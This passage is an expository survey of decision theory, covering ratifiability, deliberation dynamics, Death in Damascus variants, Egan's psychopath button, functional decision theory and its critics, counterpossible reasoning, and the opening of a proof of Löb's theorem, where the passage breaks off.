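Richard Jeffrey proposed that a decision should be ratifiable, meaning that the act still looks best to the agent once she is sure she will perform it. Neither city is ratifiable, because once she is sure she will be in one of them, she values it at 0 and the other at 10. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey introduced the requirement to make EDT agree with CDT, and later conceded that it doesn't always do so.

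Harper suggested tossing a coin. Suppose Death can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. If she is sure she will toss it, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so tossing the coin, going straight to Aleppo and going straight to Damascus are each worth 5. Since nothing looks better than the toss, it is ratifiable. Harper's general rule is to choose the best of the ratifiable options, but *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (2022) points out that this requires that agents can randomise freely. In a version by Paul Weirich, Death would know that she had tossed a coin and would come for her wherever she was.

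### Deliberating step by step

The philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation as repeated revision of an agent's act credences. For the choice between the cities, it goes like this:

1. She calculates the expected utility of each city from her current credences.
2. She averages the two, weighting each city by her credence that she will go there. This average is the value of her present state of indecision.
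3. She becomes more confident, but not yet certain, that she will choose the city worth more than the average.
4. This changes her credence about where Death is, so she goes back to the first step.

An online calculator, *Deliberation Dynamics*, uses this rule for the third step:

$$Cr_{new}(A) = \frac{k\,Cr(A) + G(A)}{k + \sum_i G(A_i)}$$

G(A) is the amount by which the expected utility of A exceeds the average, or 0 if it doesn't. A larger k makes her revise more slowly.

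Suppose k is 10 and she starts out 80% confident that she will stay in Damascus. Staying is worth 2, leaving is worth 8 and the average is 3.2, so G is 4.8 for Aleppo and 0 for Damascus. Her credence that she will stay falls to 8/14.8, or about 0.54. It falls to 0.52 and 0.51 in the next two rounds and approaches 0.5. If k is 2, she overreacts. Her credence goes from 0.8 to 0.24, then to 0.75 and 0.26, and eventually alternates between about 0.72 and 0.28. Armendt notes that she is sure to reach 0.5 if she revises continuously, and that she can still reach it in separate steps if her revisions become suitably cautious over time.

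In Newcomb's problem, the same process makes her increasingly confident that she will take both boxes, because this confidence never makes taking only one look better.

### What the resting point tells her

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. An agent who became certain that she was going to Aleppo would immediately wish she were staying. On this view, she should finish deliberating with a credence of 0.5 that she will be in each city, and having those credences is her decision. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that in many such cases this proposal depends on miscalculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers an account by James Joyce.

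Joyce holds that an agent should use all the relevant information she can get for free before she chooses. Each round of deliberation tells her more about what she is likely to do, until her probability of choosing each city is 0.5. She may then pick either one, and Joyce doesn't count her later regret against the choice. Armendt thinks CDT needs neither Joyce's requirement nor Arntzenius's, since an agent can rank her options at any moment by her current beliefs. Because deliberation takes time, he thinks it can be rational to act before those beliefs settle.

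At the resting point, she considers the two cities equally good, but she still has to choose one. A credence of 0.5 doesn't mean that she should toss a coin. Suppose that avoiding the journey by staying in Damascus is worth 1. Staying is now worth 11 − 10p, and the resting point moves to p = 0.55, where each city is worth 5.5. She is now more confident that she will stay, although she has no more reason to stay than to leave.

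Armendt's practical advice to the agent is to recognise that deliberation will end in a tie and just pick a city. This spares her a calculation that could be very hard in a less symmetrical case. But if she picks Aleppo and notices that she has, p drops to 0 and Damascus looks better by 11, so she has to stop recalculating to reach Aleppo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as an open question whether going to one city can be rational if the choice results from a stable state of indecision but isn't itself ratifiable.

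### The psychopath button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan used unstable choices to argue that CDT is false. In one of his examples, an agent can push a button that will kill all psychopaths. She would like that, unless she is a psychopath herself. She is confident that she isn't, but she thinks only a psychopath would push the button.

Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, values pushing at −90 if she is a psychopath and 10 if she isn't, and doing nothing at 0. Suppose she thinks she will push if and only if she is a psychopath, and let r be her credence that she will push. Pushing is then worth

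$$-90r + 10(1-r) = 10 - 100r$$

If r starts at 0.01, pushing is worth 9, so a first calculation under CDT favours it. But once she is sure she will push, pushing is worth −90. If she is sure she won't, it is worth 10. Neither choice is ratifiable, and her deliberation comes to rest at r = 0.1, where pushing and doing nothing are both worth 0. (Bob's leap had the same payoffs, but his confidence that he would succeed made jumping safer.)

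Egan thinks pushing is plainly irrational, because an agent shouldn't choose an act that she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Armendt replies to a similar example of Egan's, in which Mary is considering shooting a rival. She is a good shot, but most people who try to murder someone have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. If she expects to shoot, she should also expect to miss, so holding back looks better. But if she then expects to hold back, she has reason to think she doesn't have the lesion, and shooting looks better again. Armendt says Egan stops after the first of these steps without giving a reason.

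This is a fair criticism of Egan's calculation, but pushing the button still seems the worse mistake. Someone who reaches the resting point and picks "push" immediately has strong evidence that she is about to die, whereas if she picks "do nothing" she has only missed a gain of 10. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed comparing these regrets directly. Assuming she pushes, pushing is worse than doing nothing by 90, and assuming she does nothing, doing nothing is worse by 10. Neither act is ratifiable, but doing nothing comes closer, so they favour it. Jack Spencer objects that in some other cases their rule forbids an option that the agent will in fact choose and that has better prospects than any alternative.

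Schwarz questions whether a rational agent could be in Egan's starting position. If pushing were rational and she knew she was rational, she would expect to push, and then she couldn't be confident that she wasn't a psychopath. Schwarz concludes that she should be undecided, with a 90% inclination to do nothing. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, asks how she could be 90% confident that she won't push if both acts seem equally good to her. Schwarz answers that someone choosing between two equally good stacks of hay can settle on one and then be sure she will take it. This explains how the agent could be confident after picking, but the 90% is supposed to describe her while she is still undecided. The figure comes from requiring the two acts to tie, not from evidence about what she tends to do.

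In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. He also argues that CDT is committed to pushing Egan's button, which he calls A. Suppose there is a second button, B, with the same effect, but pushing it lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and is no evidence that she is a psychopath. Pushing B is better than doing nothing. If she has to push one of the buttons, CDT favours A because its payoff is 1 higher whether or not she is a psychopath. It seems to follow that pushing A is better than doing nothing.

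Schwarz replies that the value of A changes with the alternatives. A CDT agent who has to push one of the buttons expects to push A, concludes that she is a psychopath, and values A at −90. If she can do nothing instead, A is worth 0 at the resting point. So the two comparisons can't be combined to rank A above doing nothing.

### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) raises a stronger objection using a variant of the Death in Damascus case. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a coin to decide which city the agent goes to. Death can predict whether she will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. Accepting gives her an even chance of survival, whereas she will almost certainly die if she chooses a city herself.

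Lu's *On Dicing with Death* sets out Ahmed's proof that a follower of CDT never pays for the coin toss. If q is her credence that Death is in Damascus, Aleppo is worth 10q and Damascus is worth 10(1 − q). These add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more. The coin toss is worth 5 minus the fee, whatever q is, so one of the cities always looks better than the coin. Lu replies that the story needs an explanation of how Death can predict her so well and still not predict the coin, and that the intuition in favour of paying becomes less clear once this is explained.

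Schwarz looks more closely at what Death can predict in a post that is also called *Dicing with death*. If a follower of CDT ends up undecided between the cities, something other than deliberation has to break the tie. Death may or may not be able to foresee how it breaks. If indecision is what CDT requires, followers of the two theories can expect these average payoffs:

| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
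|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection depends on the third row. Schwarz argues that indecision isn't stable there. While the agent is undecided, she expects to die, but she also thinks that simply going to either city would give her an even chance of survival. Committing to a city isn't stable either, because once she expects to go there, the other city looks safer. And if she were sure she would toss the coin, she could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep the fee. So CDT doesn't permit any choice or any state of indecision.

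To make this easier to accept, Schwarz asks what she should do if the fee were the loss of her arms. Just before the toss, walking to Aleppo would seem to give her the same chance and let her keep them. This makes paying look less obviously right. But Death can predict an agent who is disposed to think this way and walk to Aleppo, so she will probably find him there. Ahmed's case remains a serious problem for CDT, because she has a real way to improve her chances and CDT gives her a reason not to take it.

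### An agent who defies predictions

Death can be right about where the man in Damascus will be only because Death doesn't tell him the prediction. If the man had heard "Aleppo", he would have stayed in Damascus and lived.

Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers someone who does see the prediction. A machine predicts people's next acts with 99% accuracy, as long as they don't see its predictions. Researchers show its predictions to a rebellious test subject, who does an act if and only if the machine gives it a probability below 50%.

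No probability is self-consistent for the rebel's act, just as none is for Demski's sentence "My credence in this sentence is below one half". Even 0.5 fails, because the rebel is certain not to do the act when he sees that forecast. A forecast of 0.5 would be right if he responded to it by tossing a coin, or if his response varied continuously with the forecast, like that of the drivers in the traffic example. He could still defy every definite prediction, because 0.5 doesn't favour either act.

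Askell traces the conflict to three assumptions:

1. There is a process that can accurately predict the outcome of any process.
2. There is a process that, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
3. The second process can use the first one's prediction.

These assumptions can't all be true. Computer scientists reject the equivalent of the first because of the halting problem: no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Philosophers usually reject the equivalent of the second for a time traveller who tries to kill his own grandfather. It is hard to believe that the rebel couldn't do the opposite of what he sees on a screen, so Askell leans towards accepting that free choice sometimes limits prediction. This claim applies to outside observers as well as the agent, but it rules out only some predictions, unlike the claim that deliberation crowds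 out prediction. Askell doesn't find it very troubling, because in these cases the prediction affects the choice it predicts.

The argument seems to have little to do with freedom. A lamp wired to turn on when the machine announces "off", and off when it announces "on", would also make the machine's prediction wrong. A second machine could predict both the lamp and the rebel if it received the first machine's announcement and its own forecast stayed private.

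Defying one's own predictions may be harder. Askell suggests that a rebel might inevitably form an accurate expectation of what he will do between deciding to act and acting. If so, he could never defy it. The agent in Damascus may be in this position, because however often she changes her mind, she eventually sets off for one of the cities knowing where she is going.

### Whether the theory is at fault

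In the original story, the problem seems to lie in the situation. If Death never makes a mistake and nobody can randomise, the agent will die whatever theory she follows, so CDT's inability to settle on a city doesn't make her worse off. The same instability arises in matching pennies, in which one player wins if both coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. A player who faces a good predictor has a reason to change any choice she expects to make. She can solve the problem by flipping her penny, because flipping is free and her opponent can't predict the result.

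The case for pushing the psychopath button depends on a belief that the agent can't keep once she expects to push, and she would be at fault if she acted on it anyway. But correcting the belief leaves the two acts tied, and many people still think that one of them is clearly wrong. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, takes Egan's examples as good reason to replace CDT with a new theory that stays as close to it as possible. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats problems like these as decisive against both CDT and EDT, and proposes FDT instead.

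Requiring ratifiable choices doesn't fix CDT in every case. Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* gives an example in which the god Dionysus predicts whether an agent will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If he predicts Aleppo or Damascus, he waits there, and meeting him has a value of −1 for her. If he predicts Homs, he releases a gas that kills everyone in the other two cities, so going to either is worth −25. A torturer is waiting in Homs, so going there is worth −10, or −20 if the people in the other cities die. Homs is the only ratifiable choice. If she is sure she is going there, she values it at −20 and the alternatives at −25. Yet if she went to Aleppo, she could expect to lose only about 1.

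Schwarz is unsure whether she should go to Homs. One could defend going there as two-boxers defend taking both boxes, by saying that Dionysus has already set his trap and Homs is the best option he has left her. In a comment on the post, Gallow says she should go to Aleppo or Damascus, because she would think Aleppo 9 better than Homs if she went to Aleppo, but Homs only 5 better than Aleppo if she went to Homs. If the gas made the other cities worth −30, that 5 would become 10, and Gallow would say she should go to Homs.

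## Choosing as if for every copy of one's reasoning

In cases like Death in Damascus, a follower of CDT treats the prediction as settled while she imagines changing the choice it predicts. FDT instead starts from the idea that if two choices come from the same reasoning, an agent shouldn't imagine one changing without the other.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised an early version of this idea in 1983, when he invited twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each friend made a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others. The payoffs were those in the earlier table, in dollars. Hofstadter reasoned that if the game has a right answer, all good enough reasoners will find it and so choose alike. Each will get 57 dollars if all cooperate and 19 if all defect, so they should cooperate. He called this superrationality. Fourteen of the friends defected and won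 43 dollars each, while the six who cooperated won 15 each.

The result doesn't refute Hofstadter, because his argument applies only among players who all reason this way and know that the others do too. But a causal decision theorist can agree that good reasoners choose alike and add that they all defect. Symmetry leaves two possible outcomes, in which everyone cooperates or everyone defects, but it doesn't show that a player may pick between them as if she were choosing for everyone.

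Lewis thought it rational to defect even against a replica. *One David Lewis defects on another* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) restates the dispute with two identical robots loyal to opposing gangs. Each would serve an extra month in prison to have the other imprisoned for a year, so neither has a friendly motive to cooperate, and both defect. A critic tells one robot that this was a mistake, because if it had cooperated, the other would have too. The robot, which follows Lewis, answers that the other would have defected regardless. The robot and the critic agree about what happened and disagree only about what the other robot would have done if this one had cooperated.

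Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* (2021) supports the critic with a more extreme case. The agent is a deterministic AI system, and a perfect copy of her is far away in an identical room, receiving identical inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for herself. Each room also has a whiteboard, and the copy draws whatever the agent draws, so the agent can make a circle appear on the distant whiteboard by drawing one on her own. Carlsmith concludes that she has a kind of control over the other room, although nothing passes between the rooms, and that she should send the million.

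A follower of Lewis could compare the copies to two clocks that strike noon together without either controlling the other. But a clock doesn't decide when to strike, and the agent can't sensibly plan to draw a circle while her copy draws a square. In this case, CDT makes her weigh outcomes that cannot occur, such as keeping her thousand and receiving the copy's million. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still say that she should compare her options with the copy's choice held fixed.

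### Setting the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, turn the critic's position into a general rule. They treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Two working calculators will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other, but both displays depend on the same sum, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. An agent's choice and her twin's likewise depend on the function that both agents compute.

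The rule is

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\arg\max}\;E\big[V \mid do\big(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a\big)\big]$$

Here P is the agent's set of credences, x is what she has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. G is a graph of what depends on what, both logically and causally. The *do* operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph and leaves the rest unchanged. The underlined FDT is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the result of the calculation she is carrying out. She can refer to it before she knows its value.

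CDT in the same notation is

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\arg\max}\;E\big[V \mid do(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x\big]$$

In a graph of the decision problem, a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on her physical act, which has no arrow to the prediction. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) instead intervenes further upstream, on a variable with arrows to both the act and the prediction.

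In Newcomb's problem, the output that the agent sets determines both her act and the prediction, so each choice has the same value to her as under EDT. She takes one box, and becoming sure that she will do so doesn't change her mind, because to consider taking both she has to suppose a different output, and the prediction changes with it. Against an exact twin, setting the output to "cooperate" is worth 3 and setting it to "defect" is worth 1.

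Death in Damascus becomes easy for an agent who follows FDT. Death will be in whichever city her procedure selects, so she stays where she is and avoids the journey. If she can pay to decide by an unpredictable coin toss, she does, whereas a follower of CDT always refuses. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Ben Levinstein and Soares, life is worth 1,000 and the coin costs 1, so under FDT the toss is worth 499 and choosing either city is worth 0.

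Levinstein and Soares add a case in which CDT forbids the most profitable act. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus, which costs 1,001. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth 1,501 to her. Her payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
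| She climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing has a lower payoff for the agent than going to either city, so CDT rules it out. But Death will be wherever she goes, so a follower of CDT goes to a city and gets 0, while a follower of FDT climbs and gets 500.

A follower of EDT would make the same choices in all these cases. The theories come apart when an act is evidence for something that doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done a million dollars of damage to her house. A predictor who never lies sends a letter asking her for 1,000 dollars, but only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound, so a follower of EDT pays. Under FDT, the output of her procedure affects whether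 the letter comes but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is t, the two outputs have these expected costs:

- Pay: 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t)
- Refuse: 1,000,000t

She refuses. For a similar reason, she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor based its prediction only on her eye colour, even if 99% of people with her eye colour took both.

### Acts and policies

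The second difference between the formulas is how they use observations. A follower of CDT updates her credences on what she sees and then chooses, whereas a follower of FDT uses what she sees only to work out which output she is setting.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert and counts her death as a loss of $1,000,000. A driver will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, an agent who follows CDT or EDT sees nothing to gain by paying. She knows this in advance, so she can't promise honestly, and the driver usually leaves her to die. Under FDT, the output "pay on arrival" has an expected cost of $10,990, mostly from the 1% chance that the driver disbelieves her, while "don't pay" has an expected cost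 of $990,000. An FDT agent therefore pays, even though she is already in the city.

In this formula, the agent sets her output for one observation at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they prefer a version in which she sets a whole policy, which lists what to do for every possible observation. They think the difference matters only when several agents are involved. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes such a case. A thousand agents reason identically and can't communicate or randomise. Each may pay 1 dollar to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets 1 million dollars, and the volunteers get nothing. Since the agents all do the same thing, either they all lose a dollar or nothing happens, so nobody should volunteer.

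If each agent has a serial number from 1 to 1,000, an agent who sets only her own act still has no reason to volunteer. The others have different numbers as inputs, so loops thinks, without being certain, that the agent would treat their outputs as independent of hers. But an agent who sets a policy can choose "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does", which is worth about 999,000 dollars to someone who doesn't know her number yet. Number 1 therefore pays a dollar, even though she knows her number and can only lose money by volunteering.

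The policy "number 2 volunteers" is exactly as good, and so are 998 others. The agents succeed only because they break ties in the same way. If number 1 followed the rule that the highest number volunteers, and number 1,000 followed the rule that the lowest does, each would wait for the other and nobody might pay. In a comment, a reader, Gurkenglas, doubts that a good theory should pick one of these policies arbitrarily when it could have the agents toss coins. If they could randomise, their best common policy would be for each to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%. Each would then receive about 992,000 dollars on average, so randomising would cost them little. It would also require no agreement about how to break ties.

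### The bomb and the blackmailer

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) objects that ignoring what one sees can be disastrous. In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs 100 dollars to take. The left box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted she would take the right box. If it had predicted she would take the left box, it would have left that box empty. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. In the version that *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* presents, she is also the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her choices again.

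Under FDT, she takes the left box despite seeing the bomb in it. If her output on seeing a bomb is "right", she can expect to lose 100 dollars. If it is "left", there is almost certainly no bomb and she pays nothing, with a one in 10<sup>24</sup> chance of dying. "Left" is therefore the better output unless she values her life at more than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong and appeals to a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the one that brings the most.

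A reply in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* rejects the principle because it rules out a wide class of desirable behaviour, such as paying Parfit's driver once the agent is in the city and knows exactly what paying will cost her. But people may approve of paying the driver out of gratitude or honesty. An agent who chooses to burn to death owes the predictor nothing, and without such a motive her choice is much harder to accept.

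Defenders of FDT also suggest that she can't be sure she is the real agent. If the predictor works by simulating her, she may be the simulation, in which case choosing "left" will keep the bomb out of the real box. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* includes this reply in a discussion of whether FDT confuses a rational act with a disposition that would be good to have. The reply works only if the predictor forecasts by simulation and the simulation could have her experiences. It also doesn't favour FDT in particular, because if she might be the simulation, her choice might cause the prediction, and a follower of CDT who cares about the real agent would also have to consider that.

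Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) makes a similar objection with blackmail. An agent can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer 1 dollar, and she is certain that nothing like this will happen to her again. Under FDT she should refuse, provided the blackmailer rarely targets people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, because avoiding the blackmail is no longer one of her options, but concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. (Yudkowsky and Soares don't think she should always refuse. In their example, the demand is 1,000 and exposure costs 1,000,000, so she pays if blackmailers wrongly target refusers more than once in a thousand cases.)

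Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by arguing that its followers get more of what they want in every "fair" problem, meaning one in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They admit they can't yet define fairness formally. Schwarz answers that among people already facing a blackmailer, followers of CDT do better, and that followers of FDT do better only if one also counts how rarely blackmailers approach them. One of Schwarz's readers replied that this is the right way to count, since a reliable predictor makes the situations in which FDT loses rarer than those in which it gains. Schwarz prefers to compare the theories across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and again grants that there is no proof this test is better.

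Schwarz also describes a case in which even the first way of counting seems not to help. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he has children and is miserable. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes Heighn, a defender of FDT, who calls the comparison with a son who follows CDT unfair because it stipulates that the father followed FDT. The CDT son benefits from his father's FDT while avoiding the misery himself, and if his father had followed CDT too, he might never have been born. This is a fair point about families, but it is less clear why it should persuade a man who already exists and can't affect what his father did.

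To design agents that do well together, Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agents want. Suppose each player in the twin prisoner's dilemma cares about the other's payoff as much as her own. Cooperating is then worth 6 and defecting 5 if the other player cooperates, while cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2 if the other player defects. A follower of CDT therefore cooperates in both cases. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

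### When two processes compute the same function

FDT requires a fact about which other processes compute the agent's function. MacAskill doubts that there is always such a fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when an ordinary calculator wouldn't. If the minus sign marks negative numbers in that country, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum. If it marks positive numbers there, both calculators do the same calculation in different notation. Their internal workings don't determine which description is right. Similarly, if a twin expressed her choice in an unfamiliar notation, whether an agent should cooperate with her might depend on a convention about what the notation means.

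FDT's defenders can answer that the label doesn't matter. Someone who sees one display can work out the other on either description, and an agent needs only a similarly reliable translation between her output and her twin's. But then FDT risks turning into EDT, because paying the termite letter was also a reliable sign of a sound house. FDT needs a link looser than running an identical program but tighter than a reliable correlation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that nobody has a full theory of functional similarity, and that FDT needs one if a predictor runs only a decent approximation of the agent. FDT and EDT also share the separate problem of how much an imperfect likeness should count.

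### Supposing the impossible

The deepest objection is that FDT requires reasoning about impossible outcomes, even when the copy is exact. A deterministic procedure has only one possible output for a given input. If the agent's procedure returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, it is mathematically impossible for it to return "both", just as it is impossible for 6,288 + 1,048 to equal anything but 7,336. Yet to evaluate taking both boxes, she has to work out what would follow if it did return "both". A statement about what would follow from something impossible is called a counterpossible. FDT depends on some counterpossibles being true and others false. For example, "if my procedure returned 'both', the opaque box would be empty" has to be true, and "if my procedure returned 'both', the opaque box would be full" has to be false.

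Schwarz raises three worries about this supposition. First, mathematicians suppose impossible things, such as that there is a largest prime number, in order to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could conclude that the box would be empty, that it would be full, and that it would contain a round square. Second, she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while she makes the supposition. If arithmetic implies that her procedure returns "one box", she can't also be certain that it returns "both" without breaking the laws of probability. Third, the supposition is about a general function, not a single event, so it is unclear what else should change with it. If FDT had a different output in this problem, it might also have a different output in others, and an agent might then choose an act here because of the benefits of choosing some other act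 elsewhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares described the problem as "technical rather than philosophical". They pointed out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also notice when others are predicting them and think sensibly about what would follow from choosing differently. The formula takes the graph G as given, just as CDT takes a causal graph as given, so it doesn't need a general theory of counterpossibles. But Pearl explained how to discover causal graphs by observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

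The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. Someone who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can treat both answers as possible, and an agent who hasn't finished deliberating may be able to do the same with her own output. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT based on this idea, in which the agent conditions on her output instead of intervening on it. This version fails once she has worked out what she will do, because the other output then has probability 0. The appeal to human good sense is also doubtful, because one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what would be in the box if the agent took both.

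Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, but *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* offers FDT more help. Kocurek argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles. "The number of planets could have been nine" is true if it means that there could have been one more planet, and false if it means that the number eight could have been nine. "My procedure could have returned 'both'" is ambiguous in the same way. The agent's particular function could not have returned anything else, but she could have used another function. On this second reading she is supposing something possible, and Kocurek thinks that this still leads her to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to stay in Damascus. Schwarz had similarly asked why she doesn't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes.

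She can avoid the impossible reading unless she is certain which function she uses and would stay certain of it while supposing that it had a different output. People are almost never in that position, but an AI system that can read its own source code might be, and FDT's developers had such systems in mind.

The ordinary reading seems to work best when the other party has examined the agent. If she had used a different function, a predictor who studied her would have found that function instead. But a stranger on the other side of the universe who happens to share her function would presumably have kept it even if she had used a different one, and their choices would no longer match. To get cooperation between them, she has to suppose that the function they share had a different output, which is again the impossible supposition. So the ordinary reading may preserve FDT's verdict about boxes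 but not the verdict that acausal trade would need.

Kocurek thinks the difficulties can be solved for agents that do need counterpossibles. Some existing theories add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them by their similarity to the actual world. Others extend causal graphs to include mathematical facts. Kocurek's own approach treats an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what words mean. To suppose that a procedure returns "both", one considers the interpretations that make that sentence true and checks what else is true under them.

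This also answers Schwarz's worry about probability. Within the supposition, the agent's words "not" and "and" may have unusual meanings, while the theorist who describes her credences uses those words normally. The agent can then be certain of something she would express as a contradiction, even though her credences, as the theorist describes them, obey the laws of probability. It remains open which reinterpretations are reasonable. Kocurek says that this depends on context. The answer matters for FDT because it favours taking one box if the predictor's forecast changes along with the agent's output under the chosen interpretation, and both boxes if it doesn't.

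jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that no theory will supply what is missing. The title alludes to the fable in which the mice agree to hang a bell on the cat but have nobody to do it. In the essay, published in October 2026, jessicata (the researcher Jessica Taylor) uses the term "computational logical counterfactual" for a supposition that a program does something on a given input that it doesn't in fact do. The setting is a consistent mathematical theory that can prove what any program returns, if the program finishes. Suppose a program returns 1. The theory proves this, so adding the assumption that the program returns 2 produces a contradiction, from which everything follows. Proof within the theory therefore can't separate the consequences that FDT needs from those it must exclude.

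jessicata goes further and concludes that computational logical counterfactuals don't exist. On this view, asking which of them are true isn't a well-posed problem, and because FDT needs them, nobody can adequately formalise it. The conclusion is meant for the formula above and not for relatives of FDT, such as the version that conditions on logical facts. An earlier critique, *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, considers a robot that learns its own source code, takes act X, and later simulates the code and finds, unsurprisingly, that it outputs X. One of the two alternatives is to say that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. The other is to let the robot's choice affect what it expects its source code to be, which is close to Kocurek's ordinary reading.

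FDT's defenders can reply that CDT has the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a deterministic agent can take only one act, so a follower of CDT also imagines something that can't happen. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a customer who sues a robot for not delivering a pizza by the shortest route. The robot insists that the short cut would have taken six hours. Because the robot is deterministic, its program made taking the short cut impossible, and nobody can compare its claim directly with what happened.

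This reply shows that an impossible supposition can still be useful, but the two theories do not face equal difficulty. The court could send another robot along the short cut and time it. Physicists can calculate what would follow if something altered the robot's position, even if no law of nature would allow the alteration. But researchers cannot run the same program on the same input and get a different answer. They can run a slightly different program, but then they have to decide which other programs to change with it, which they were supposed to learn from the graph.

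A rule for drawing the graph would settle the matter in FDT's favour. The rule would take a description of a world that contains the agent and return the dependencies, without anyone first deciding what they should be. It would have to connect the agent to a predictor who models her, but not connect her to her termites, and give the same answer when someone rewrites a program in an equivalent form. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, tried to lay philosophical foundations for such a rule but gave only an informal sketch. A proof that no rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions would support jessicata instead. Until someone produces either the rule or the proof, FDT is precise only for problems in which people already agree on the dependencies. Some logicians have tried to do without the graph by designing agents that search for proofs about what follows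 from their own acts and choose accordingly.

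## Agents that act on proofs about themselves

An agent that searches for proofs starts with its own source code and a description of the world that contains it. It tries to prove statements of the form "if I do A, I get x", then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. Soares and Fallenstein discuss this design alongside a graph-based one in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

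The agent works in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express statements such as "this program returns 5" and "PA has a proof of S" (written □S). A technique called quining lets a program refer to its own text, so the agent can look for theorems about what it will do. These theorems are predictions of its own choice, and they are correct if PA's axioms are true.

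### Löb's theorem

The logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to "H is provable in PA". H is true if PA proves it and false otherwise, so both answers look self-consistent, as every credence was for Bob before his leap. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA does prove H, so only one answer is possible.

His theorem covers any sentence S. If PA proves "if S is provable, then S", then PA proves S. With ⊢ for "PA proves", this is

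$$\text{if } \vdash \Box S \to S, \text{ then } \vdash S$$

PA can prove "if S is provable, then S" only when it can also prove S. An article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If PA's axioms are true, everything it proves is true, so "if S is provable, then S" holds for every S. One would therefore expect PA to prove every such statement.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

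1. Suppose L is provable. Then PA also proves "if L is provable, then S".
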